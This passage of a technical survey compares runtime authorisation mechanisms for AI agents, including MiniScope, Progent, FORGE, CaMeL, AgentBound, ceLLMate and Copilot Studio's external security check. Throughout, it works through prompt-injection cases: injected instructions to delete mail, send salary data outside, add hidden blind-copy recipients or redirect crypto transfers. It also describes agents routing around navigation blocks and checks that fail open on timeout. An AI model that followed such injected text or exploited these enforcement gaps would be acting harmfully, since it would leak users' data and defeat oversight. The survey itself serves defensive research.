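subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for each planned call, over the scopes v that cover it

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 otherwise. Each scope's weight is the number of API methods it authorises, although developers can substitute another measure. The constraint ensures that at least one selected scope covers each call. For example, suppose two calls each have a narrow scope that authorises four methods, while a third scope authorises six and covers both calls. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give a total weight of eight, so the solver selects the third scope, which has a weight of six.

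More than one set of scopes may have the lowest cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss this possibility. Two such sets could expose different data, and counting methods would give no reason to prefer either.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with synthetic requests modelled on ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Their abstract reports that it added 1–6% delay compared with an agent without it, while their introduction reports 1–7%. When commercial language models chose the scopes instead, they found the best set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models did so 20–34% of the time. The solver also identified six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18–60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

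In one MiniScope example, the outcome depends on how the user answers a permission request. She asks her agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks for full access to Gmail, which includes sending and deleting messages. She refuses, and the task stops. If she had agreed, perhaps because she wanted to send a reply, MiniScope would have allowed the deletion too.

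MiniScope would not stop the assistant from adding an outside address to the email to Alice. The original and altered emails use the same tool and scope, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only the arguments of a permitted call. A broker could check the details of the operation as well as its scope. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches the description. If the description included the recipients, the custodian would reject the altered email.

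### Managed platforms and Cloudflare's design

Cloud platforms already place some checks outside the agent. Surapani and colleagues examine one managed service, Amazon Bedrock Agents, through its official documentation. Each agent runs under a role in IAM, Amazon's access-control system, and uses short-lived credentials for that role. Developers organise an agent's tools into action groups. The function behind each group has a policy that specifies which role may call it and can also limit calls to a particular account or agent.

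If the role has no permission to call the mail function, IAM blocks the call, whatever the model proposes. But the credentials identify the agent, not the user who made the request or the task she set. IAM can allow or block the mail function, but it cannot limit the agent to sending the approved summary to Alice. Surapani and colleagues find the same pattern in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure.

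Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* sets out a more ambitious design for Cloudflare, a network and security services company. It is a reference architecture, so it describes what each component should do and gives no test results.

An organisation approves a template for each kind of task. When a task begins, an access engine compares the template with the authority of the user and the agent, and grants only the permissions that all three allow. The agent cannot expand these permissions during the task. An identity broker then issues a credential that expires no later than the end of the task. The harness, which carries out the agent's tool calls, holds the key needed to use the credential, and the model never receives the key.

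For each call, the harness fixes the complete request, including the recipient, before submitting it to the access engine for authorisation. It then executes exactly the request that the engine authorised. Otherwise, an email's recipient could change after the check but before the email is sent, and a DPoP proof would not reveal the change.

A second check operates on outgoing network traffic, including connections from programs that the agent starts. If an agent bypasses the harness and tries to open its own connection, the network can block the destination. But the network usually cannot inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, so it cannot enforce a rule about recipients unless the traffic passes through a trusted point that decrypts it.

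The design includes a Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions after an agent receives protected data. Silverlock gives the example of a finance agent that collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a company channel. At first, the agent is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and its support system.

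One of the ledgers contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to, but the harness blocks the attempt because the task no longer has that permission. The network would also block a direct connection. The agent can still post its summary, in a fixed format with no free text, to a channel the model cannot change.

Waiting for every enforcement point adds a delay that Silverlock does not quantify. If any of them fails to respond, the harness withholds the report and the task cannot continue. The harness and the network depend on the same policy and task state, so they are not fully independent. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination that the policy allows, an output format that permits too much, or a route that the checks do not cover.

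The design also assumes that each task has one fixed source of authority. If an agent answers questions in a channel shared by two people with different permissions, it may use information that only one of them can access. Limiting it to information both can access would make it less useful. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to solve this problem end to end.

### Confining connectors and browsers

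A sandbox can restrict actions that the agent's software never reports. An MCP server running on the user's computer normally has the same access to files and the network as the program that started it. The mail connector could therefore read a private key or contact an unknown server without the model proposing a tool call for either.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) runs each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the machine. A manifest lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. At run time, the user approves specific folders, addresses and variables within those capabilities. AgentBound makes only those folders available and blocks connections to other addresses, without changing the server's code.

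In tests on four servers with known malicious or vulnerable behaviour, AgentBound stopped two that tried to contact a different host. It did not stop a third, whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server, or a fourth with a database vulnerability. In tests on ten servers from a public security challenge, AgentBound stopped the attacks on six and missed those on three. On the tenth, it stopped the attack only when the attack targeted system resources. The missed attacks stayed within the permissions or did not use system resources.

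The email with two recipients would get past AgentBound in the same way. The container has to let the mail connector reach the mail service, and it does not check who will receive the message.

Writing a manifest takes time, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate them from each server's code. They asked the maintainers of 96 servers to review the generated manifests. From these reviews they report 80.9% accuracy, but 74% of the maintainers did not reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 cases still under discussion. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched theirs on 787 of 816 capabilities. Most of the errors were omissions, which would block legitimate work.

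The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Debian Linux machine. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, but this normally happens only once per session.

Agents that operate a web browser need a different boundary. They usually work in a browser where the user has already logged in, so they use her session without a separate token. Their tools are actions such as clicking and typing. A click at the same position may open an email or delete it, depending on the page, so a rule about clicks would be of little use.

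Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, found that restricting navigation was not enough. When they blocked an agent from going directly to a website, it searched for the site and clicked on the result. Their system, a browser extension, instead checks the HTTP requests the browser sends. For instance, a request to a certain GitLab address adds a login key to the user's account, no matter how the agent triggers it.

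To interpret these requests, ceLLMate needs an "agent sitemap" that describes the action each request performs. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to publish these maps. A policy can then refer to actions and their details, for example by allowing an Amazon order only if it costs less than $50. A language model selects suitable policies for the user's task from those developers have written.

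In tests, ceLLMate enforced policies that blocked the prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark. Enforcing them increased delay by 7.25–15%. Language models selected and filled in policies with more than 94% accuracy. The remaining errors matter because the extension would enforce a policy even if it was too broad.

The protection also works only if the agent stays inside web pages and cannot change browser settings, read local files or use developer tools, and if no other extension interferes with the requests. ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted text led to a request, so it would allow the email with two recipients if the policy let the user's agent send any email from a webmail page.

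These delay figures cannot be compared directly with each other or with MiniScope's. AgentBound's per-operation figure covers short operations such as reading a file, while MiniScope's percentage comes from comparing complete agent runs.

### One denied call at different placements

Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical attack to show what a well-informed check could do. A user asks her calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One of the invitations contains text, added by an attacker, asking for her salary information to be sent to an outside email address.

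1. The system gives the assistant permission to read the calendar for that week, but no permission to write or send anything.
2. The assistant requests the week's meetings. The enforcement point allows the call because it falls within the task.
3. The calendar returns the invitations, and the system labels their contents as untrusted.
4. The assistant tries to retrieve the user's salary from the personnel system. The enforcement point refuses because the task does not cover that system and the request derives from untrusted text.
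5. The assistant tries to send an email to the outside address. The enforcement point refuses again, because the task includes no permission to send and untrusted text may not trigger that kind of action.
6. The enforcement point records the attempted call, the rule it applied and the source of the request.
7. The user can review the refusal. She may confirm it, narrow the permission or allow the action once.

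The system can make either refusal without recognising the invitation as an attack. It does need to know the task's limits and where the request came from, and both pieces of information are available at few of the points where a call can be checked.

A check beside the model can examine the email's tool name and recipient, but it cannot connect the request with the invitation unless the orchestrator supplies that history. A sub-agent could also send the email by a route that bypasses this check. A check in the tool adapter reliably has the recipient and could block emails to outside addresses, but it could not distinguish this email from one that the user had asked to send to an outside address.

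A gateway in front of the mail service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without information about the task, it must either refuse every email to outside addresses or allow this one. Only the orchestrator, with a record of where each piece of information came from, can refuse the email for both reasons given at step 5.

If the call bypasses the orchestrator, Surapani and colleagues rely on the mail service to refuse it, which works only if the service has grounds to do so. It would reject a call made with a token limited to reading the calendar, but accept one made with a stored token that has the `mail.send` scope. They leave the sandbox out of this comparison. It could block the assistant's connection to the mail service, but not if other tasks needed that connection.

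The email to Alice would be harder to judge because the user did ask the assistant to send something. A missing permission justified refusal at step 5, but the email would have that permission, so the check would have to rely on whether the address came from the company directory or a comment.

### Three configurations compared

Surapani and colleagues also assess how well three complete arrangements meet their requirements for agent authorisation. The first uses MCP with OAuth 2.1 inside a single organisation, and the second is Amazon Bedrock Agents. In the third, an agent passes part of a task to an agent at another organisation through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. The two organisations share no identity system, policies or logs.

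| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a call through every party behind it | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State the delegated authority explicitly | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Prevent authority from growing as agents pass it on | None | None | None |
| Limit how agents combine information across calls | None | None | None |
| Make authority expire or allow its withdrawal | Substantial | Substantial | None |
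| Check each call independently of the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep reliable records of who did what | Partial | Substantial | None |

Surapani and colleagues made these judgements from documents, without attacking or testing any of the systems. They based the first two columns on specifications and platform documentation. They assembled the third configuration themselves as an illustration, so its ratings do not describe a particular product.

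MCP with OAuth 2.1 is rated "substantial" for checking each call because the connector validates the token and its scopes every time, although according to the same row it has no policy for arguments or for the sequence of calls. Bedrock Agents gets the same rating because every call goes through IAM, which decides at the level of actions and resources.

According to Surapani and colleagues, the strongest arrangement available today would combine MCP's scope limits with Bedrock's agent identity and logging. It would also need a separate enforcement point that examines each call's arguments and the calls before it.

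## How a policy decides on a call

Wherever the recipient check runs, a decision point has to apply a policy to the proposed email and return a result. The policy can use seven kinds of information, if the enforcement point can supply them.

| Input | In the email to Alice | A condition that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee who made the request | She works on the project |
| Agent | Her assistant | Assistants may write only to company addresses |
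| Tool | `send_message` | The task needs this tool |
| Arguments | Alice's address and a file name | The message has one recipient |
| Resource | The contents of the file | They match the version her manager approved |
| Task grant | Send the approved summary to Alice | The recipient is Alice |
| History | Searches of the folder and the directory | The address came from the directory |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime security systems, lists five possible results. The decision point can allow the email, change it, deny it, ask a person to approve it, or defer the decision until missing information arrives.

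A rule that checks both the recipient and the attachment could look like this:

```
allow send_message
when  to == "alice@example.com"
and   hash(attachment) == "9f2c...e1"
else  return "Send only the approved summary, and only to Alice."
```

The call contains only the file's name, so the enforcement point has to fetch the file, compute the hash and then send exactly the file it checked. The rule restricts only the arguments it lists, so if the mail tool accepts blind-copy addresses, the assistant could still send the summary to Alice and a hidden recipient.

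### Rules on a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules of this kind to every tool call. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare values, check whether a list contains an item, or match a text pattern.

1. It selects the rules for the tool named in the call.
2. It puts the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them.
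3. It inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions all hold.
4. If that rule allows the call, the call proceeds unchanged. If it forbids the call, Progent ends the run, asks the user or returns an error to the agent.
5. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

An email to Alice and an outside address would fail the condition on `to`, so Progent would block it at step 5. The agent would receive an explanation and could try again with Alice alone.

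A language model writes the policy but takes no part in these five steps. It drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything else, and may propose a new one after a tool returns a result. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks her agent to do what Alice requests in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes a policy that also allows tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

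An attacker could exploit these updates, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update is an expansion if it allows any call that the old policy did not, even if it removes a hundred permissions and adds one. Otherwise it is a narrowing. Progent compares the two policies using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that the new policy allows and the old one does not. Progent applies narrowings automatically and submits expansions for approval. If an injected instruction leads the model to add a permission to email an attacker, the solver detects the expansion regardless of the model's reasoning.

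This guarantee prevents permissions from growing unnoticed, but the permissions can still be wrong. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant email anyone, because the user named Alice without giving an address. If a forged document then supplies an outside address for Alice, the model may propose a policy that allows email only to that address. The solver would accept the new policy as narrower, since the old one already allowed that address.

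Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines benign utility as the share of user tasks an agent completes when there is no attack, and the attack success rate as the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The August 2024 version of gpt-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. To simulate a careless user, the researchers approved every expansion automatically.

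Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before, but they plot these results in charts and give no percentages in the text.

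Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. With human review of the initial policy and each expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, although the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise and reject malicious addresses. They also excluded two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because the permissions the task needs also allow that booking.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) later compared its own enforcement layer with Progent on AgentDojo, using the same model for both. It reports a weighted average difference of 1.6 percentage points in Progent's favour. The comparison used handwritten policies, so it did not test Progent's automatic policy writing.

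*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a trial of two newer models on 20 combinations of a banking task and an injected instruction. Neither model completed the attack even without a defence, so adding a gateway with a strict list of permitted calls could not lower the attack success rate. The gateway did block seven attacker-directed calls that the models proposed, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced task completion without an attack from 100% to 80%. The trial used a single published attack, so it provides little evidence of how the same models would respond to attacks written for them.

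### Permissions that carry duties

Progent's rules determine whether a call may run. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that organisations also need rules about what must happen after a call. Their June 2026 prototype, AgenticRei, has four kinds of rule. Permissions and prohibitions work much as they do in Progent, with calls denied by default. An obligation attaches a duty to a permitted action, and a dispensation releases an agent from a duty.

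AgenticRei reduces each call to a subject, an action and a resource, then queries a logic engine outside the language model. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the head of information security. AgenticRei permits the installation and includes the duty to notify in the result the agent receives. It also registers a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. The notification therefore comes after the installation, and missing the deadline does not undo the installation.

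Rules can also conflict. A company might have one rule that prohibits all exports of regulated data and another that lets an agent export the data with a credential from the compliance office. AgenticRei settles the conflict with an explicit priority between the two rules, so their order in a list does not affect the outcome. The engine can also reason about categories. If the company's data model classes a children's cancer record as a health record, a ban on reading health records applies to it even if the ban does not mention cancer records.

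In preliminary tests on one machine, AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds per decision, most of it spent communicating with the engine. Joshi and colleagues note that the prototype only matches the names of credential issuers and does not verify their signatures, so the figure excludes the verification time a real deployment would need.

### Rules on a sequence of calls

An assistant may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email. A policy applied to each call separately would allow both, even if the email disclosed the file to an outsider. To stop this, the decision point needs information about what the assistant read before it proposed the email.

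*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) records this history as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge connects it to any later event it may have influenced. The paper's system, FORGE, evaluates policies over the graph in Datalog, a logic language developed for database queries. The rules below follow one of the paper's examples, and `:-` means "if".

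```
untrusted(E) :- outside_text(E).
untrusted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), untrusted(F).
private(E)   :- confidential_file(E).
private(E)   :- depends_on(E, F), private(F).
deny(A)      :- external_email(A), untrusted(A), private(A).
```

The second and fourth rules spread each label from an event to everything that depends on it, through any number of steps. If the assistant read the comment in the shared folder and then the confidential summary, an email to an outside address would depend on both, so FORGE would block it.

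The graph records possible influence. It marks each model response as depending on every message in the conversation the model received, because nobody can tell from outside which ones mattered. If Alice worked for another company, the rule would therefore block both the email the user wanted and the one the attacker wanted.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how much policies reduce task completion on AgentDojo. Their baseline agent, whose prompt repeated the user's request, completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Adding FORGE's policy reduced this to 62.5%, and an information-flow policy reduced it to 33.2%. FORGE's policy lowered attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, and the information-flow policy gave similar protection. Most attacks already failed against the baseline, so the policies lowered attack success by only about 13 percentage points, while task completion fell by 21 points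 with FORGE's policy and 50 points with the information-flow policy.

Enforcing rules can also increase task completion. Palumbo and colleagues also translated the rules of an airline and a shop into Datalog and tested them on simulated customer service with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The tasks required agents to follow the company's rules, and an agent that received an explanation for a blocked call could correct its mistake.

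### Labels on individual values

If one model reads all the material for a task, a label on any of it may spread to everything the model proposes. CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits this by separating planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a planning model writes a Python program that fixes the order of the tool calls, while a quarantined model processes untrusted data. For the email to Alice, the program might be:

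```
summary = find_file("approved summary")
address = look_up("Alice")
send_message(to=address, attachment=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. If the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only a value. The comment in the folder cannot add a second recipient, because the planning model has already written the program with only one recipient.

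The comment could still corrupt a value. If the program took Alice's address from a document instead of the directory, an attacker might supply a false one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL handles this. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and tracks which values the program used to compute others. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". For this email, it could require that the address came from the directory and that Alice may read the summary. If the program added salary figures to the message, the function could require that she may read those too.

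*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses this design in a formal language and proves a noninterference theorem, which limits how changes to protected inputs can affect outputs. In its example, an agent answers an email that contains an injected instruction, and the instruction cannot change the subject or body of the reply. The proof assumes correct labels, so it would not help if the directory held a false address.

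Fides, also from 2025, tracks labels on data as the agent makes calls and receives results. One label describes the data's confidentiality and another its integrity, meaning how far the system trusts it. According to Zhou and Zhang, trusted code around each tool assigns labels to the tool's results or carries them over from the tool's inputs. Someone therefore has to label the original data sources in advance, as Shi and colleagues point out.

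Both systems need exceptions, or an agent could never act on anything it read in an untrusted document. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification permits the release of restricted data. Zhou and Zhang warn that a narrow format does not justify either exception. For example, a workflow might accept only "yes" or "no" from a document on whether a draft is ready for external release. The answer contains little information, but it determines whether confidential material leaves the company, so the system still has to establish that the answer's source has the authority to approve the release.

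Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL reduces task completion and requires developers to change the agent's internal design, whereas developers can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop in task completion will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better planning would not help with tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as the request to do whatever Alice's email asks, because they need an exception that lets the text influence the plan.

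### Limits that several agents share

The two agents in Zhou and Zhang's shopping example need a shared record of purchases to stay within the user's limit of one. A simple count fails if both agents read it at the same time, because each sees that one purchase remains and places an order.

The system must check the count and reduce it in one indivisible step, known as an atomic reservation:

```
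if remaining >= 1:
    remaining = remaining - 1
    record reservation "p-17" for agent A
else:
    refuse
```

No other request can run between the check and the subtraction. Agent A reserves the only purchase, and agent B's request fails before it contacts a shop.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrowing budgets and permissions whenever one agent delegates to another. Narrowing each agent's limit separately would not prevent the double purchase, so the rule must cover all the delegated agents together.

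Timeouts create a similar problem for a single agent. Suppose agent A orders the item and receives no reply. A cannot tell whether the shop processed the order. If A resends the order with the same identifier, `p-17`, a shop that detects duplicates will not sell a second item.

This works for ordinary software because a retry repeats the original request. An agent may instead respond to a timeout with a new plan, such as choosing another shop, splitting the order or switching tools. Zhou and Zhang point out that the new attempt lacks the old identifier, so nothing marks it as a repeat. A second shop would therefore treat `p-18` as a first order.

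The reservation can block a second purchase even when the agent submits it under a new identifier. If `p-17` still holds the only permitted purchase, the system refuses `p-18`, whichever shop the agent has chosen. This works only if every purchasing tool uses the same record. If the original order failed, the reservation blocks the task until the system releases it, but releasing it too early risks a second purchase. The system therefore has to find out from the first shop what happened to the order.

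When the agent retries the email to Alice, it might re-plan and post the summary in a chat instead. A limit of one email would not prevent this duplicate. The policy would have to count deliveries of the summary, and each tool's adapter would have to report those deliveries in the same terms.

### Calls that return new authority

A permitted call can also give an agent new permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated computer with read-only access. The provider charges the correct price and delivers a machine, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the purchase has passed, yet the agent can now do far more than the user intended.

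Their proposal separates buying a resource from being allowed to use it.

1. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system authorises it.
2. The system reserves the money or other allowance.
3. It sends the request to the provider.
4. A broker receives the new resource and keeps it in quarantine, so the agent cannot use it.
5. The system examines the provider's records to establish what the resource can actually do.
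6. It compares those powers with the task's limits, together with everything the agent already has. If they fit, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker.

The comparison at step 6 has to cover combinations of credentials, because checking each one separately would allow pairs that the policy forbids. For example, a policy might let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing to the web, but not both.

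Spending limits are a poor substitute for these checks. If the task allowed only one worker, an agent could still register four free ones under different names, and a spending limit would not stop it. If a provider refunds a purchase but the credential still works, the agent recovers its budget without losing any authority. The system should therefore keep counting the credential until someone destroys it.

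Zhu and Wang tested a staged path from an MCP client to Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. The cases were fixed in advance and used deterministic calls, so they tested the enforcement logic more than its resistance to an inventive attacker. The design also needs reliable information from providers. In an audit of 32 units of documentation and schemas from five sources, none on its own supplied everything required for step 6.

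### When to defer

Zhu and Wang's system refuses to activate a resource if evidence is missing. Errico's AARM gives such cases their own class, one of four.

- Forbidden actions are always blocked, whatever the context. Deleting a production database is an example.
- Context-dependent denials cover actions that the policy normally allows but that conflict with the session so far. An agent may read customer records and may send email, but it should not email outsiders immediately after reading the records.
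- Context-dependent permissions cover actions that the policy normally denies but that the user has clearly requested. Deleting database records may be acceptable if she asked the agent to clear her test data.
- Context-dependent deferrals cover actions for which the available information is insufficient, ambiguous or contradictory. Errico's example is an agent that starts to replace a credential outside the usual maintenance period.

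The argument for deferring a call is that the system sometimes lacks the information to justify either allowing or denying it. If the record of the manager's approval is temporarily unavailable, allowing the email might disclose a draft, while denying it might stop legitimate work. Holding the email until the record can be checked avoids both risks. The decision point should then evaluate the whole call again, in case anything else has changed.

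Errico specifies what a system must do and leaves the method to developers. The two middle classes depend on whether an action fits the user's purpose, and a fixed rule can determine that only if someone anticipated the case. Otherwise, a model or a human reviewer makes the decision.

### Who writes the policy

All these systems enforce whatever policy they are given, so someone has to write a correct one. An organisation cannot write a separate policy for every request its employees make, and a general policy broad enough for every task will permit too much for most of them.

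Deriving the policy from the task removes much of this work. Progent's initial policies, produced this way, cut attack success to 2.5% without any updates. Two other systems from 2025 take related approaches. According to Zhou and Zhang, Conseca derives a policy only from context designated as trusted, while DRIFT predicts the sequence of functions a task will need and restricts their parameters. Shi and colleagues object that both rely on a language model's policy without a deterministic check. But Progent's own solver compares each update with the previous policy, so it cannot check whether the initial policy reflected what the user wanted.

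A task description may contain little detail. The request to email Alice, for example, does not give her address or identify the approved file. A cautious initial policy would allow only the searches for the address and the file, and the user would be asked to expand it once the assistant had found both. The user would see the address before the message went out, but many ordinary requests would also be interrupted.

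A policy derived from the agent's plan has a different weakness, because it includes whatever access the plan calls for, even if another plan would need less. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system first look for an adequate plan within the permissions the user has already granted, and request more only if it finds none.

Organisations can also start from policies they have already written. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, and tests it on AgentDojo with agents based on Gemma and Llama models. Without the rules, 46.5% of attacks on the banking tasks succeeded against Gemma and 44.1% against Llama. With the rules, none of the attacks the benchmark counted led to a harmful call on those tasks.

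On the travel tasks, both agents created a calendar event that an attacker had requested, because the compiled rule was less strict than the policy clause it came from. The Llama agent also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had given in her request. The written policy did not forbid this, so even a perfectly translated rule would have allowed it. The benchmark's count does not include some injected payments to payees the user already knew, or nine cases in which the Llama agent carried out deletions ordered by an attacker.

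Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement in the original policy text has at least one rule in the translated policy, and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. These checks could have caught the weak calendar rule, but not the missing ban on sending passport numbers.

### Wrong descriptions of tools

A correct policy can also fail if a tool's description omits something the tool does, such as contacting the network. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) therefore treats descriptions as untrusted and gathers further evidence by recording a tool's requests to the operating system, running the tool in a simulated environment to observe its effects, and analysing its source code. It converts the findings into facts that logical rules can use to decide whether to admit a tool and to check later calls.

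The test of ToolGuardian used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions. The logical rules classified 88% of the tools correctly from their descriptions, system requests and observed effects, with an F1 score of 0.86 for denials. F1 combines the share of denials that were correct with the share of malicious tools denied. If each tool received a single verdict, these figures mean that ToolGuardian admitted two malicious tools and blocked no harmless ones. Source analysis exposed more dangerous behaviour but also made ToolGuardian block more harmless tools with powerful functions.

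Ravindran and Deochake compared three ways of deciding on calls: logical rules, conventional code with risk scores, and a language model that received the same facts and instructions. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls and about differences between declared and observed behaviour. In this small test, the content of the policy mattered more than the method of applying it. Testing a tool before use can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and a tool's definition may change after approval.

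### Cumulative use of information

A policy can limit purchases by counting them because each purchase is a clear unit, but information is harder to limit. Suppose a policy prohibits the assistant from disclosing a colleague's salary but lets it say whether the salary is above a given amount. Each answer reveals little, but each well-chosen question can halve the remaining range, so 20 answers are enough to identify one figure among more than a million.

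Labels of the kind used by FORGE, CaMeL and Fides can show that every answer depends on the salary. A policy could then block all the answers, or declassify and allow them all. The labels do not record how much the answers have revealed together. Neither Progent's conditions on arguments nor AARM's record of a session supplies a numerical limit.

Zhou and Zhang describe one system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. This history is necessary because someone could spread questions over several days or several agents. To limit total disclosure, the system would also need to measure what each answer reveals and reserve part of the allowance before answering, as with the purchases. The measurement is straightforward for yes-or-no questions about a number, but none of these systems provides a way to do it for a written summary of a confidential document.

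## Model and human reviewers, time limits and failed checks

Fixed rules cannot settle every question about a call. If the assistant adds a covering paragraph to the email for Alice, a rule can check her address but not whether the paragraph reveals more than the summary does. A language model or a person can make that judgement, but either may be slow, make mistakes or fail to answer. The enforcement point therefore needs a set way to handle a call when no decision arrives.

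### Copilot Studio's external check

Organisations use Microsoft Copilot Studio to build their own agents. An administrator can connect these agents to an outside security service, such as Microsoft Defender, another company's product or one the organisation has written. Whenever an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends the service a request and waits for the answer. Microsoft's developer documentation, as of June 2026, calls this request `analyze-tool-execution`. For the email to Alice, a shortened version might look like this:

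```
{
  "plannerContext": {
    "userMessage": "Send the approved summary to Alice",
    "thought": "The directory has Alice's address",
    "previousToolOutputs": [ ... ]     // includes alice@example.com
  },
  "toolDefinition": { "name": "send_message", ... },
  "inputValues": {
    "to": "alice@example.com",
    "bcc": "someone@outside.example"
  },
  "conversationMetadata": { ... }      // agent, user and organisation
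}
```

The request can also include recent chat messages. With this information, the service can work out that the user named one person, the directory returned one address, and the hidden recipient came from neither. It could reply:

```
{
  "blockAction": true,
  "reasonCode": 112,
  "reason": "The blind-copy address is outside the company."
}
```

If `blockAction` is true, the agent stops and tells the user that her message was blocked. If it is false, the tool runs. The service cannot remove the hidden recipient and let the rest of the email go.

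A service may not use all the context it receives. According to Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, CrowdStrike's AIDR product receives the conversation with these requests but analyses only the tool's name and inputs. It therefore could not tell whether the user had asked for the blind copy. Some AIDR rules normally remove sensitive data from a request, but in Copilot Studio they only report the problem, and the call goes ahead unchanged.

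The service has one second to answer. When Microsoft announced the feature in September 2025, an agent that received no answer in time would proceed as if the service had approved the action. By February 2026, Microsoft's administrator documentation described a setting for late answers and errors. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", so Copilot Studio runs the tool when an answer is late or the check returns an error, unless an administrator has chosen "Block the query". Pangea describes the same two options. The June developer documentation does not mention the setting, but it still describes a late answer as permission, which matches the default.

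A blocked call leaves a record. In a January 2026 example from Microsoft, someone sends a finance agent an invoice with hidden instructions to search for confidential information and email it out. Defender blocks the search, the agent's activity history shows the block, and the security team receives an informational alert. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender still blocks calls if the organisation has not connected the Microsoft 365 connector, but the alerts do not appear.

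The record is less clear for calls that run. The 2025 announcement promised audit logs of every interaction with the outside service, but Microsoft's May 2026 list of Copilot Studio audit events has no separate event for the service's decision. An investigator relying on those events might be unable to tell an approved call from one that ran because the service timed out.

### Failing open and failing closed

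When no answer arrives, a check fails open if the enforcement point lets the call run and fails closed if the enforcement point blocks it. Failing open keeps agents working during an outage, but an attacker who can slow the checker down may get a harmful call through. Failing closed prevents this, but an outage at the security service stops every agent that depends on it. The better choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the call.

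| Kind of call | If the check fails open | If it fails closed | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary data, such as Alice's directory entry | Little is exposed | The task stalls | Open |
| Reading confidential data | A later call may disclose it | The task stalls | Closed, unless a reliable check controls what leaves |
| Reversible write, such as a draft or calendar entry | Someone must find and undo a bad change | The change is late | Open, if the service keeps the old version and logs the missed check |
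| Irreversible action, such as an email or a payment | Nobody can be sure of reversing it | The action is late | Closed |

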